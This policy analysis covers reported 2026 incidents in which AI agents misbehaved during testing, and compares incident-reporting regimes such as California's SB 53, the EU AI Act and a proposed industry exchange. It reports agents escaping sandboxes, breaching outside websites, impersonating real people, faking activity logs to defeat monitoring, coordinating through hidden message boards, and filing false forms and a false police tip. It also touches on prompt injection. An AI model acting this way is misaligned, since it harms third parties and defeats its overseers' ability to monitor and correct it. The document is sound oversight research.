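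### What outsiders found

Several failures became public because someone other than the developer noticed them. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident*, by Liu and Gold, describes how the model used fake identities to deceive real people and tried to plant malicious code. Anthropic's own review followed on 23 October, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). The review found that the model was very hard to turn away from the attack once it had begun.

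Independent researchers found about 18,000 posts on an old German-language wiki by AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were supposed to read the web without writing to it, but they used the wiki to share answers. The researchers' best guess, in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, is that OpenAI employees found out and stopped it, because the posts dropped sharply a day later. If so, OpenAI knew about the problem before the public did. The researchers could read only the agents' posts, but OpenAI has the agents' recorded reasoning, which would show more about why they did it.

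Reuters then reported, citing six independent investigators, that OpenAI's agents had left messages on ten more websites, including a chemistry teacher's. OpenAI told ITPro that it was reviewing the most severe cases first, that spam of this kind was a lower priority, and that the AI community had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

More reports came out in September. Mint reported in *OpenAI agents hacked US government websites* that OpenAI's agents had also been active on the websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, though the conduct it describes appears to have been aggressive browsing rather than hacking. The research lab Transluce reported failed attempts to break into the website of Canada's national archive. It thought the attempts resembled the work of OpenAI's agents but could not confidently attribute them.

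By late September OpenAI had notified "dozens of third parties" and was publishing anonymised summaries of what had happened to them. The blogger Zvi, in *What Also Happened*, accuses OpenAI of slow disclosure and of burying news on Friday afternoons. He also says disclosure was slow because there were too many cases to sort through quickly and because OpenAI was letting the affected organisations decide whether to go public. Letting them decide seems fair, since they may not want to advertise a weakness. But it leaves outsiders unable to check a summary against the victim's own records, which is how OpenAI and Hugging Face had established what happened in July.

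Anthropic also learned of one lapse from an outside tip in April. A few workers at data-labelling contractors had used a flaw to access models outside their assigned work, and the route had been open for several weeks. Anthropic contained the lapse within 90 minutes of learning of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

### Visa forms and a false police tip

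On 9 October Anthropic published a report on failures in tests that had nothing to do with hacking. One model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them. Anthropic reported them to the government itself, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

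Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was making up and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders, and submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone near the scene. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data or buy anything, but The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the company as saying that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". A spam filter caught the tip, and no detective saw it.

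The police did not know about this until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then publicly called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable. That complaint was reasonable, since a false lead can waste investigators' time and distress a family. But Anthropic drew this criticism by disclosing something it could perhaps have kept secret.

### Two accounts of one failure

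In the autumn two small organisations published separate accounts of the same failure. Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI models, wanted to see whether agents would break rules when given an impossible task. It told them to fetch the official answers to nonexistent mathematics problems, and never to give up. The problems were supposedly from FrontierMath, a test set run by the research organisation Epoch AI.

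On 20 October about 40 agents began probing Epoch's live website. Epoch noticed and set up a channel for agents to write to its staff. In three hours the agents sent 487 messages, some in the names of real employees, and 36,411 requests to a decoy Epoch had planted. Trajectory discovered the activity while reading the agents' transcripts and told Epoch the next morning, according to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*. The two agreed to continue on a local copy of the site. On 23 October some agents worked out that they were on a copy and went back to the real site. Epoch consented to further tests from 26 October, and Trajectory suspended all its testing on 2 November, according to Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?*.

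Trajectory and Epoch published post-mortems on the same day, although no regulator required them to, as Neely (2026) points out in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*. Trajectory admitted that it had not asked Epoch's permission before the first test, and that oversight had lapsed when a manager went on medical leave. Epoch proposed three minimum standards for companies that test AI: informed consent beforehand, active monitoring during the test and a full report afterwards.

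In a candid account from a small organisation, a useful detail can also identify someone. The detail about the manager is useful because it shows that the safeguard depended on one person being at work, and the account attributes the failure to that arrangement rather than to the manager. But colleagues would know at once who the manager was. NASA's analysts would probably have cut the detail, and readers would then have learned less about the cause.

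Epoch could describe what the agents sent to its website, and Trajectory could describe what they had been doing when they sent it. Trajectory said the agents were running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch said it had not independently verified this.

### How long people waited to be told

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* lists three delays that have become common reference points: 72 days for the Philadelphia tip, 84 days for a breach of an Australian government Medicare portal by OpenAI's agents, and roughly four months for a breach of three companies by Google's Gemini. The article is an opinion piece by a co-founder of Mitiga, a security company. The table includes these cases alongside the others, and a dash means that the published accounts cited in this section give no date.

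| Event | When it happened | Developer or tester detected it | Affected party told | Made public | Who disclosed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 16 July | Hugging Face |
| Three break-ins in Anthropic's tests | April onwards | 23–24 July | 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Fourth Anthropic incident | January | August | – | September | Anthropic |
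| Mythos 5 in the UK institute's test | Summer | – | – | 4 August | UK AI Security Institute |
| Attempts on Canada's archive website | 28 May and 9 June | – | 28 September | 28 September | Transluce |
| Medicare portal, Australia | – | – | 84 days after the breach | By late September | – |
| Gemini breach of three companies | May | – | – | About September | – |
| Visa forms | May and August | – | – | 9 October | Anthropic |
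| Philadelphia police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | Anthropic and the police, same day |
| Epoch AI's website | From 20 October | 20–21 October | 21 October | By 13 November | Epoch and Trajectory, same day |

The Philadelphia figure of 72 days is correct, counting from 18 July to 28 September, the dates in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. It covers the time until Anthropic found the tip. The police learned of it after 81 days and the public after 83.

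TechRadar's figure of 84 days for Australia is the time from the breach to the day OpenAI notified the country. The article gives neither date, so readers can't check the figure against it. The four months for Google is the time from the breach to Google's confirmation of it, which may have come well after Google or the victims knew. These figures measure different things, so they shouldn't be used to rank the three companies. The comparable figure for Philadelphia is 81 days, almost the same as Australia's 84.

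Anthropic's first disclosure drew less criticism for slowness than OpenAI's, though at least one of Anthropic's victims had waited longer than Hugging Face. Hugging Face heard from OpenAI nine days after the break-in began, when it had already shut the agents out. Anthropic sent its notices on 27 July, at least 88 days after the earliest incidents, which were in April.

Where the dates of detection and notification are both known, most of the delay came before the company knew about the failure. Anthropic took 72 days to detect the Philadelphia tip and nine more to tell the police. In the July case, it took at least 85 days to detect the earliest incidents and three more to send notices. A deadline that starts when a company discovers a failure would therefore have informed the Philadelphia police about a week sooner, whereas reading the records earlier could have informed them two months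 sooner.

Victims can also lose evidence when they are told late. According to a TechRadar article, organisations typically keep such logs for 90 days, so a victim told after 84 days has less than a week to save its own record of the event. If the logs are deleted first, the developer's account may be the only one left.

### Whether disclosure sped up learning

One company's disclosure clearly led a competitor to look for the same fault. Both companies also say they changed how they work, but most of the changes followed their own failures, and it is hard to tell how much reading about the other's failures influenced either company.

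OpenAI stopped training the main model involved in the breach on 25 July, restricted network access across its research systems, and extended the automated monitoring of its models' reasoning. It says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents entered Hugging Face. On 27 June, staff could let the test continue because nobody had shown that it was dangerous. Under OpenAI's new rule, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

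Anthropic had a similar problem. Its automated monitors had flagged faulty training tasks, but human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false positives, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. After the July incidents, it also paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and built a filter that blocks an agent's attempt to escape and alerts a person. It asked outside testers to check before every test that the environment is sealed, to confirm that the task is solvable, and to tell a model what it must not do rather than what it supposedly cannot do. Anthropic credits OpenAI's account with persuading it to also make its test environments harder to break out of, because OpenAI's models had broken out of a closed environment, while its own had used access that was left open.

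Anthropic also used OpenAI's details in an experiment. It trained a model on 80 tasks in which models could earn rewards by cheating, then placed it in simulations based partly on the Hugging Face breach. The model tended to break out of its simulated environment and attack simulated outsiders. Neither the same model before that training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. Anthropic concludes that rewarding cheating can produce this kind of behaviour, though it does not consider cheating the only cause. Another language model simulated the results of every action, so the experiment is weaker evidence of what would happen on real systems. Still, Anthropic could hardly have built these scenarios if OpenAI had published only a one-paragraph notice that an incident had occurred.

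The evidence that failures became rarer is much weaker, because several kinds recurred. On 20 September, less than a month after the technical report, one of OpenAI's most advanced models got out of its test environment again. OpenAI paused the model and announced the escape the following Friday. Zvi, who is otherwise harshly critical of the company, thinks it was responding much faster by then. That would be a kind of learning, since the warnings in May and June had led to no such pause.

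Anthropic's model filed some of its visa applications in August, after the company had stopped its hacking tests and searched their records. The test that produced the Philadelphia tip ran until late September. Anthropic had first searched hacking tests, where OpenAI's failure had occurred, and then other internal tests of unreleased models. The search may have missed Haiku 4.5 because that model had already been released.

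In Trajectory's test, which was also not a hacking test, agents turned a shared store of software packages into a message board, the same behaviour OpenAI had described two months earlier. Trajectory was studying impossible tasks and had set one on purpose, so the agents' misbehaviour is weak evidence that nobody had learned anything. The missing safeguards are better evidence. Trajectory now recommends strict isolation even for tests unrelated to hacking, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*. In these cases developers and testers seem to have learned the lesson for the kind of test where it first appeared, but to have been slower to apply it to other kinds.

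This evidence comes from a handful of organisations over about four months, with no comparison group of developers who worked without the disclosures. The number of published accounts also isn't a measure of how often agents misbehaved. A TechRadar article counts roughly 30 incidents disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October, and estimates the real number at over 80. About half of the 30 affected an outside party. Zvi cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents between them. Many of those may prove trivial, but the companies choose which ones the public can read about in detail.

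Some of these disclosures were not entirely voluntary. OpenAI had little chance of keeping the July breach quiet, because Hugging Face already had the name of its server and would probably have worked out the rest. Neely makes the same point about the autumn post-mortems, which he attributes to "the certainty that the other party would publish". Anthropic's disclosures in July and October are better evidence of willingness, because most of its victims had noticed nothing. But OpenAI had disclosed first, and Anthropic would have looked worse if it had stayed silent and somebody had found the incidents later.

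Candid reporting may also expose developers to legal costs. The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". OpenAI's report, which has entries for 26 May, 27 June and 5 July, is the kind of candid account that Hoefer warns could help a plaintiff.

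## Deciding what has to be reported

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A California law requiring AI developers to report their most serious failures had been in force for just over six months, but OpenAI did not have to report the breach. State officials placed it below the law's threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Lawmakers and researchers have since argued about where to set such a threshold, which depends partly on what the reports are for and who will read them.

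### Seven choices in designing a reporting system

Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* divides the design of a reporting system into seven choices. The table applies each one to NASA's aviation system and to the California law, SB 53.

| Choice | Options | NASA's system | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Learning | Mainly accountability |
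| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies, outsiders, governments | Individuals, to an agency that does not regulate them | Developers and the public, to the state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety | Safety, and some thefts of model weights |
| Level of risk | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Everything short of an accident | Harm, and one kind of deception by a model |
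| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory for developers |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, then anonymous | Confidential |
| Follow-up | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Alerts, a database and a newsletter | Official review and a yearly report to the legislature |

In a safety incident, an AI system harms people or property. In a rights incident, it violates someone's legal or human rights, and in a security incident, an outsider attacks the AI system. A hazard is a flaw in a system, and it becomes a situation once the system interacts with the outside world. For example, a hole in a test environment is a hazard, and putting an agent in that environment creates a situation.

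The choices constrain one another. A system meant for learning needs people to volunteer their mistakes, which they won't do if the agency receiving the reports might fine them. Wei and Heim found that systems designed for both learning and accountability are rare, and suggest that a government that wants both may have to build a separate system for each.

### What other industries require and what they leave to volunteers

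Wei and Heim studied nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Mandatory reporting in these industries generally covers severe harm, while reporting near misses is usually voluntary.

A legal duty to report harm brings in reports. Manufacturers, who have to report, supply an estimated 90 per cent of the reports in MedWatch, the US drug regulator's database, according to one analysis that Wei and Heim cite. It may also make companies more careful. Where states made companies report data breaches to the attorney general, consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1 per cent on average.

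But severe harm is too rare to teach people much. In one hospital study, less than 1 per cent of reported incidents caused major harm and about 82 per cent caused none, so collecting only the worst cases would have left out nearly all the reports. Voluntary reporters also know things that the main reporter does not. In American aviation, air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the reports of aircraft hitting birds and other wildlife, and added details to another 7 per cent that others had filed.

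Voluntary systems can also fail. The US railway regulator copied NASA's aviation reporting system and had NASA run the new one, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Having a trusted organization receive the reports was evidently not enough. AI developers may be more like the railways than the airlines, because they compete partly by keeping technical details secret and have almost no unions that could sign the kind of agreement that protects airline staff.

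These cases support a legal duty to report a short list of serious events, with a voluntary channel for everything else. Dixon and Frase (2024) had already argued for a mixed system, based on other industries, in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*. Wei and Heim add that a company can file a mandatory report in stages, with a brief notice soon after discovery and the details later, so that it can warn others before it finishes its investigation.

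AI companies already have one voluntary channel for reporting to each other. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement by Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others to share information about exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to models, and dangerous capabilities. It says it is unclear how the agreement works in practice. An agent that misbehaves in a test fits these categories only loosely.

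### California's SB 53

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which means any of four events:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk by its scale: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
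- A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The first of these is narrow. If a thief copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft under that heading until somebody was hurt.

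A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially through a state website, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The law exempts the reports from public-records requests. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report to the legislature every year on the incidents it has reviewed, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Breaking the law can cost a developer up to $1 million per violation, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente*.

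Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the first three headings clearly did not apply.

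The fourth is less clear. The law's exclusion covers only deception, and only in a test "designed to elicit this behavior", whereas OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore overstates the exclusion when it says that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. METR's investigation found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks much like deceiving a developer to defeat its monitoring. It is a matter of judgement whether this also showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Officials could reasonably decide that it did not, since the agents were after the answers to a test, but a developer could not have been sure of that decision beforehand.

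Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. A narrow definition makes compliance hard to judge, because the state receives no reports from a developer that hides its incidents or from one that has none worth reporting.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California on 22 August to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants the law to make developers monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. That description fits the Hugging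 Face breach almost exactly, but it would leave out the false police tip in Philadelphia, where the model bypassed no security and took no data. The proposal is also about monitoring, and a developer can monitor its models without reporting what it finds.

### The European Union and New York

The EU's AI Act also defines a "serious incident" by its consequences, but with a lower threshold. It counts a single death or serious harm to one person's health, a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The definition therefore covers rights as well as safety. Wei and Heim note that most reporting systems do not cover both.

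This definition applies to two reporting duties. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will have to report them to national regulators, starting in December 2027 at the earliest.

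OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to. The breach killed nobody, and lawyers could dispute whether stolen credentials count as serious harm to property. But OpenAI signed the voluntary code of practice that spells out the duty to report. The code lists serious cybersecurity breaches among the events to report and allows five days to report them, so a company in doubt has good reason to notify.

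New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it covered none of the 2026 incidents. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 treated a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as a reportable incident if it was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face breach would have had a fair chance of qualifying under that version. Later amendments brought the act much closer to California's law, but with a reporting deadline of 72 hours instead of 15 days.

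China has required providers of generative AI to report illegal content to the government since August 2023, but that rule concerns what chatbots write more than what agents do. Illinois became the first American state to require outside safety audits, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, and a December 2025 executive order from President Trump discourages states from passing their own. Wiener called the order outrageous in Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), and California was still applying its law in August.

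### Control incidents and near misses

Three US agencies took a different approach on 16 October 2026, when they published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced agents. The three were the National Security Agency (NSA), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the agencies write "super intelligence" (SI) where most people write AI because an executive order requires it.

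According to two lawyers' summary in the National Law Review, an "SI control incident" occurs when an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator has set. A "control near-miss" is an event that falls short of an incident but presents "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one". Neither definition requires anyone to be hurt. The agencies' examples include contacting outsiders without permission and making unauthorised payments.

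Under the agencies' definition, the operator's limits can be "explicit or implicit", so the definition probably covers the false police tip. Anthropic's instructions to the model that sent the tip did not rule out submitting forms, and if limits had to be written down, the tip might not count. But a request to practise on web pages implies that the model should not give evidence in a murder case.

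A criminal can hide commands in a web page that an agent then reads and obeys, an attack known as prompt injection. Under the guidance, the agent's actions are not "uninstructed", so this is not a control incident. An opinion article in TechRadar calls this exclusion a blind spot. The exclusion makes some sense for developers, because an agent that obeys a criminal has a different fault from one that breaks out on its own, but it makes less sense for the affected organisation, which suffers the same damage and may not know the cause for weeks.

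Under the guidance, organisations should notify the affected parties, meet their legal duties, and then voluntarily tell NIST and the NSA about control incidents and near misses. They should explain what the agent did and why, as well as which systems it compromised. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that they should tell the public "as early as feasible" where appropriate. The guidance is not binding, but lawyers in the National Law Review expect its definitions to appear in contracts, insurance forms and lawsuits. According to MeriTalk, NIST is also considering broader guidance on harm from misuse and malfunction, but has set no deadlines.

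### Three events under each definition

Suppose California, the EU, New York and the three agencies each had to classify the Hugging Face breach, the 20 incomplete visa forms that Anthropic's model submitted, and a harmless failed attempt. In this last case, which is invented, a firewall blocks an agent that tries to connect to an outside website during an offline coding test.

| Definition | Status | Hugging Face breach | Visa forms | Blocked attempt |
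|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No, according to state officials | No | No |
| EU, general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 | Probably, and OpenAI did notify | Probably not | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Probably not | No | No |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Voluntary, since October 2026 | Yes, as an incident | Probably, as an incident | Perhaps, as a near miss |

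The visa forms fit the agencies' example of unauthorised contact with an outside party, but it is unclear whether 20 incomplete forms are "significant". The blocked attempt is harder to classify. An incident was reasonably foreseeable if the firewall was the last barrier and the agent was looking for ways around it. But if the agent made one request, was blocked and went back to its task, almost nobody would call that a near miss.

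The three laws mostly define an incident by how much harm it did, whereas the agencies define it by whether an agent went beyond its instructions. The agencies' definition is therefore the only American one that clearly covers the breach, but nobody has to follow it.

### GovAI's case for a wider duty

GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses, as well as failures during training, testing and a company's internal use of its models. It points out that the public heard about the 2026 failures from developers, victims, government testers and independent researchers, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. The EU's law may have prompted a notification in the Hugging Face case, but GovAI notes that the EU doesn't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

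The argument for including testing is hard to dispute after 2026. Most of the failures disclosed that year happened in training or testing, and a reporting system limited to deployed models, meaning those released to users, could have missed nearly all of them. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) had recommended a mandatory system for incidents after deployment.

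In California, GovAI's recommendation on near misses would make more difference than its recommendation to add tests and internal use. SB 53 does not restrict incidents to released models, and its reporting form must include a question about internal use. The breach fell outside the law because nobody was hurt.

The dates in OpenAI's own account allow a rough test of that recommendation. Staff traced an alert to the agents' message board on 27 June. If that had been a reportable near miss, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, the day after the break-in at Hugging Face began. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 30 June, 11 days before the break-in. So a wider definition of what must be reported would have done little for Hugging Face without a shorter deadline.

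Even a prompt report would have required someone at OpenAI to recognise the event as reportable, and someone at the state office to understand the report well enough to act on it. Prompt reporting would probably have helped more by warning other developers sooner. A warning passed on in early July might have led Anthropic to search its own records two or three weeks earlier. For this reason, GovAI also asks that the lessons reach the whole industry, and would pair the wider reporting duty with a trial of safe harbours for companies that report early.

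### Objections to a wider duty

Trivial reports could bury the serious ones. Wei and Heim warn that a threshold set too low can inundate the people who have to read the reports. They also cite an estimate that near misses in medicine are up to 300 times as common as harm. If the same ratio held for AI, the roughly 30 incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October would imply up to about 9,000 near misses in four months. NASA handles more reports than that in a single month, at about $24 each. But a pilot's report is a page or two, whereas an analyst might have to read hours of an agent's transcripts to understand one near miss. The figure of 9,000 may also be far too low, since OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly looking into tens of thousands of security incidents between them.

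Agents also make it hard to define what one report should cover. If a rule counted every attempt, the single test by Trajectory Labs would have produced more than 36,000 reports, one for each request to Epoch AI's decoy. The rule therefore has to treat the whole test as one event. For blocked attempts, a regulator could ask for regular totals instead of individual reports. California already does something similar with risk assessments, which large developers summarise for the state every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

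Vague wording is a more serious problem, because companies exploit it. When American rules were unclear about which safety documents carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed or that they concerned safety. One later recalled cars for a fault it had denied. Some states excused companies from reporting a data breach if the stolen data was encrypted, so companies kept quiet even when the thief had also taken the key. In states that closed this gap, consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1 per cent.

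A company that would rather not report can also get around the wider definitions by deciding that an agent's action was not "significant" or that the risk was not "reasonably foreseeable". California's requirement of death or injury is clear, but it is the wrong test, because the 2026 failures taught developers a good deal without injuring anyone.

Aviation has clear reporting rules for some events that harm nobody. Danish controllers must report when two aircraft come closer together than the permitted distance. Because the test is distance, the controller does not have to judge how close the aircraft came to disaster. A comparable rule for AI might require a report whenever an agent gains access to, or sends something to, an outside system that its operator had not approved. The Hugging Face breach and the visa forms would count, but the blocked attempt would not. Such a rule would leave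 out some useful near misses, including part of what OpenAI's staff saw in June, but a voluntary channel could collect those. The rule would also force developers to write down which systems an agent may use, which the October guidance already recommends.

Small developers might struggle with the cost of reporting. A stated aim of SB 53 is to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Only developers who have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must report incidents, and only those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. Reporting incidents is cheap compared with publishing a framework, because a company with no incidents has nothing to file. A duty to report near misses would cost more, because companies have to monitor their agents to notice near misses.

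But exempting companies by size leaves a gap. SB 53 requires a model's developer to report an incident, but not a company that tested the model, such as Trajectory Labs or Irregular. If the tester doesn't tell the developer, the developer may never learn about the incident. A simple requirement for testers to tell the developer would close that gap with little extra work, and contracts could impose it without a new law.

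For many companies, the larger burden may be having to report the same event several times. By 2023, American cybersecurity rules included at least 45 reporting requirements from 22 federal agencies, some of them overlapping. AI reporting rules are multiplying too, with deadlines of 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and, for a serious cyber breach, five days under the EU's code. Wei and Heim describe one remedy from the US Coast Guard, whose National Response Center takes a single report of a chemical spill or railway accident and passes it to every agency that needs to know.

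## Choosing who receives reports and what protection they give

The Coast Guard's centre passes each report to every agency that needs it, including any that can fine the sender. That may not discourage many reports of chemical spills, which are hard to hide. But an AI developer can often keep a failure to itself, so before reporting one, it will want to know who will read the report and what they may do with it.

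### Four possible recipients

A regulator can act on the reports it receives. In November 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published recommendations that would give the state more power to do so. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), they would widen incident reporting, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and let the state order a company to shut down a dangerous model immediately in an emergency. If an agent is still attacking someone when the report arrives, the power to stop it matters most. But a developer that reports to an office with this power risks losing the use of its model, and may not report a doubtful case. The FAA handed pilots' reports to NASA in 1975 for a similar reason.

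Reporting to a public body is less frightening when that body has no enforcement power. The closest American candidate for AI may be NIST, which writes technical standards but does not enforce them. The October guidance already asks organisations to send voluntary reports to NIST, but also to inform the NSA, an intelligence agency. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) had argued for a federal hub that would collect voluntary reports of serious risks and harms, from cyber threats to illegal discrimination. The government would analyse the reports and write new standards if needed.

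Companies don't automatically trust a public body, though. In 2026 the US government set up Gold Eagle, a clearing house for software vulnerabilities that advanced AI models discover. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a law firm's alert, traces it to an executive order on AI and security. Companies take part voluntarily, and FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, warned that they would hesitate if sharing exposed them to lawsuits, hurt their reputations or raised antitrust concerns, which can arise when competitors exchange information. Few railway companies joined NASA's rail scheme, despite NASA's good reputation.

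An industry exchange has the most expertise because its members build and run the systems, and they can repair their own without waiting for an order. Its weakness is a lack of independence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs the existing agreement under which Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others share information. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* describes the aim as getting usable information quickly to the right people, but the companies largely decide who those people are. The Future of Life Institute describes the agreement's scope as narrow, covering threats to national security and public safety such as biological weapons and advanced hacking.

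An independent non-profit could receive reports without competing with developers or enforcing rules against them. One example is the AI Incident Database, which its founder models on aviation's practice of archiving and analysing past accidents, but it mostly collects incidents that journalists have already reported. METR has the expertise to examine an agent's behaviour in detail, but it could examine the Hugging Face breach only because OpenAI gave it access, and OpenAI limited the work to seven days of events. Needing a developer's permission to investigate makes a non-profit less independent.

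| Recipient | Developers' trust | Expertise | Independence from developers | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Lowest, because it can punish them | Varies, and may have to be hired | Usually high | Fines and orders |
| Public body without enforcement power | Higher, if regulators agree not to use the reports | High if it employs researchers | High | Alerts and advice |
| Industry exchange | Mixed, because members compete | Highest | Low | Shared tests and recommendations |
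| Independent non-profit | Depends on its record | High at a few organisations | High, unless developers control its access | Publicity |

None of the four possible recipients is likely to both receive candid reports and be able to compel repairs. In aviation, NASA collects the reports and the FAA promises to go easier on pilots who file them. A reporting system for AI could divide the work the same way, with either a public body or a non-profit collecting the reports. The choice of collector probably matters less than whether regulators promise leniency, because neither collector can make that promise for them.

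### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The most detailed proposal so far is a draft plan for an industry exchange, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, published it on 4 August 2026. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) credits the draft to members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations. The drafters included staff from the chip company Nvidia, the security firm CrowdStrike and from Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had breached less than a month earlier.

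According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would have to report an incident if an AI system entered or exploited someone else's system without permission, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after the AI's operator suspected that it had no permission. They would also have to report certain near misses. An operator's honest belief that the target was a simulation "may explain an incident, but it does not remove the duty to report it". That wording would cover Anthropic's July incidents, in which the models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access.

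Members would work to these deadlines:

- They would notify affected organisations as soon as possible, and customers within 72 hours if there was a credible exposure of their data.
- They would send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days.
- They would publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, unless security, legal or investigative reasons prevented it.
- They would describe their repairs within 90 days.

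The deadlines would have changed little in July, assuming that they run from when a company discovers its role. OpenAI connected the breach to its own agents by 20 July, so its first report would have been due on 24 July, three days after it told the public. Anthropic had found its three incidents by 24 July, so its report would have been due on 30 July, the day it published them.

Reporting near misses could have made more difference. If the alert at OpenAI on 27 June had qualified as a near miss, a confidential report would have been due by 2 July, nine days before the break-in began. SAFE would have had to understand the warning and circulate it in that time, and it is unclear whether a new organisation could do that.

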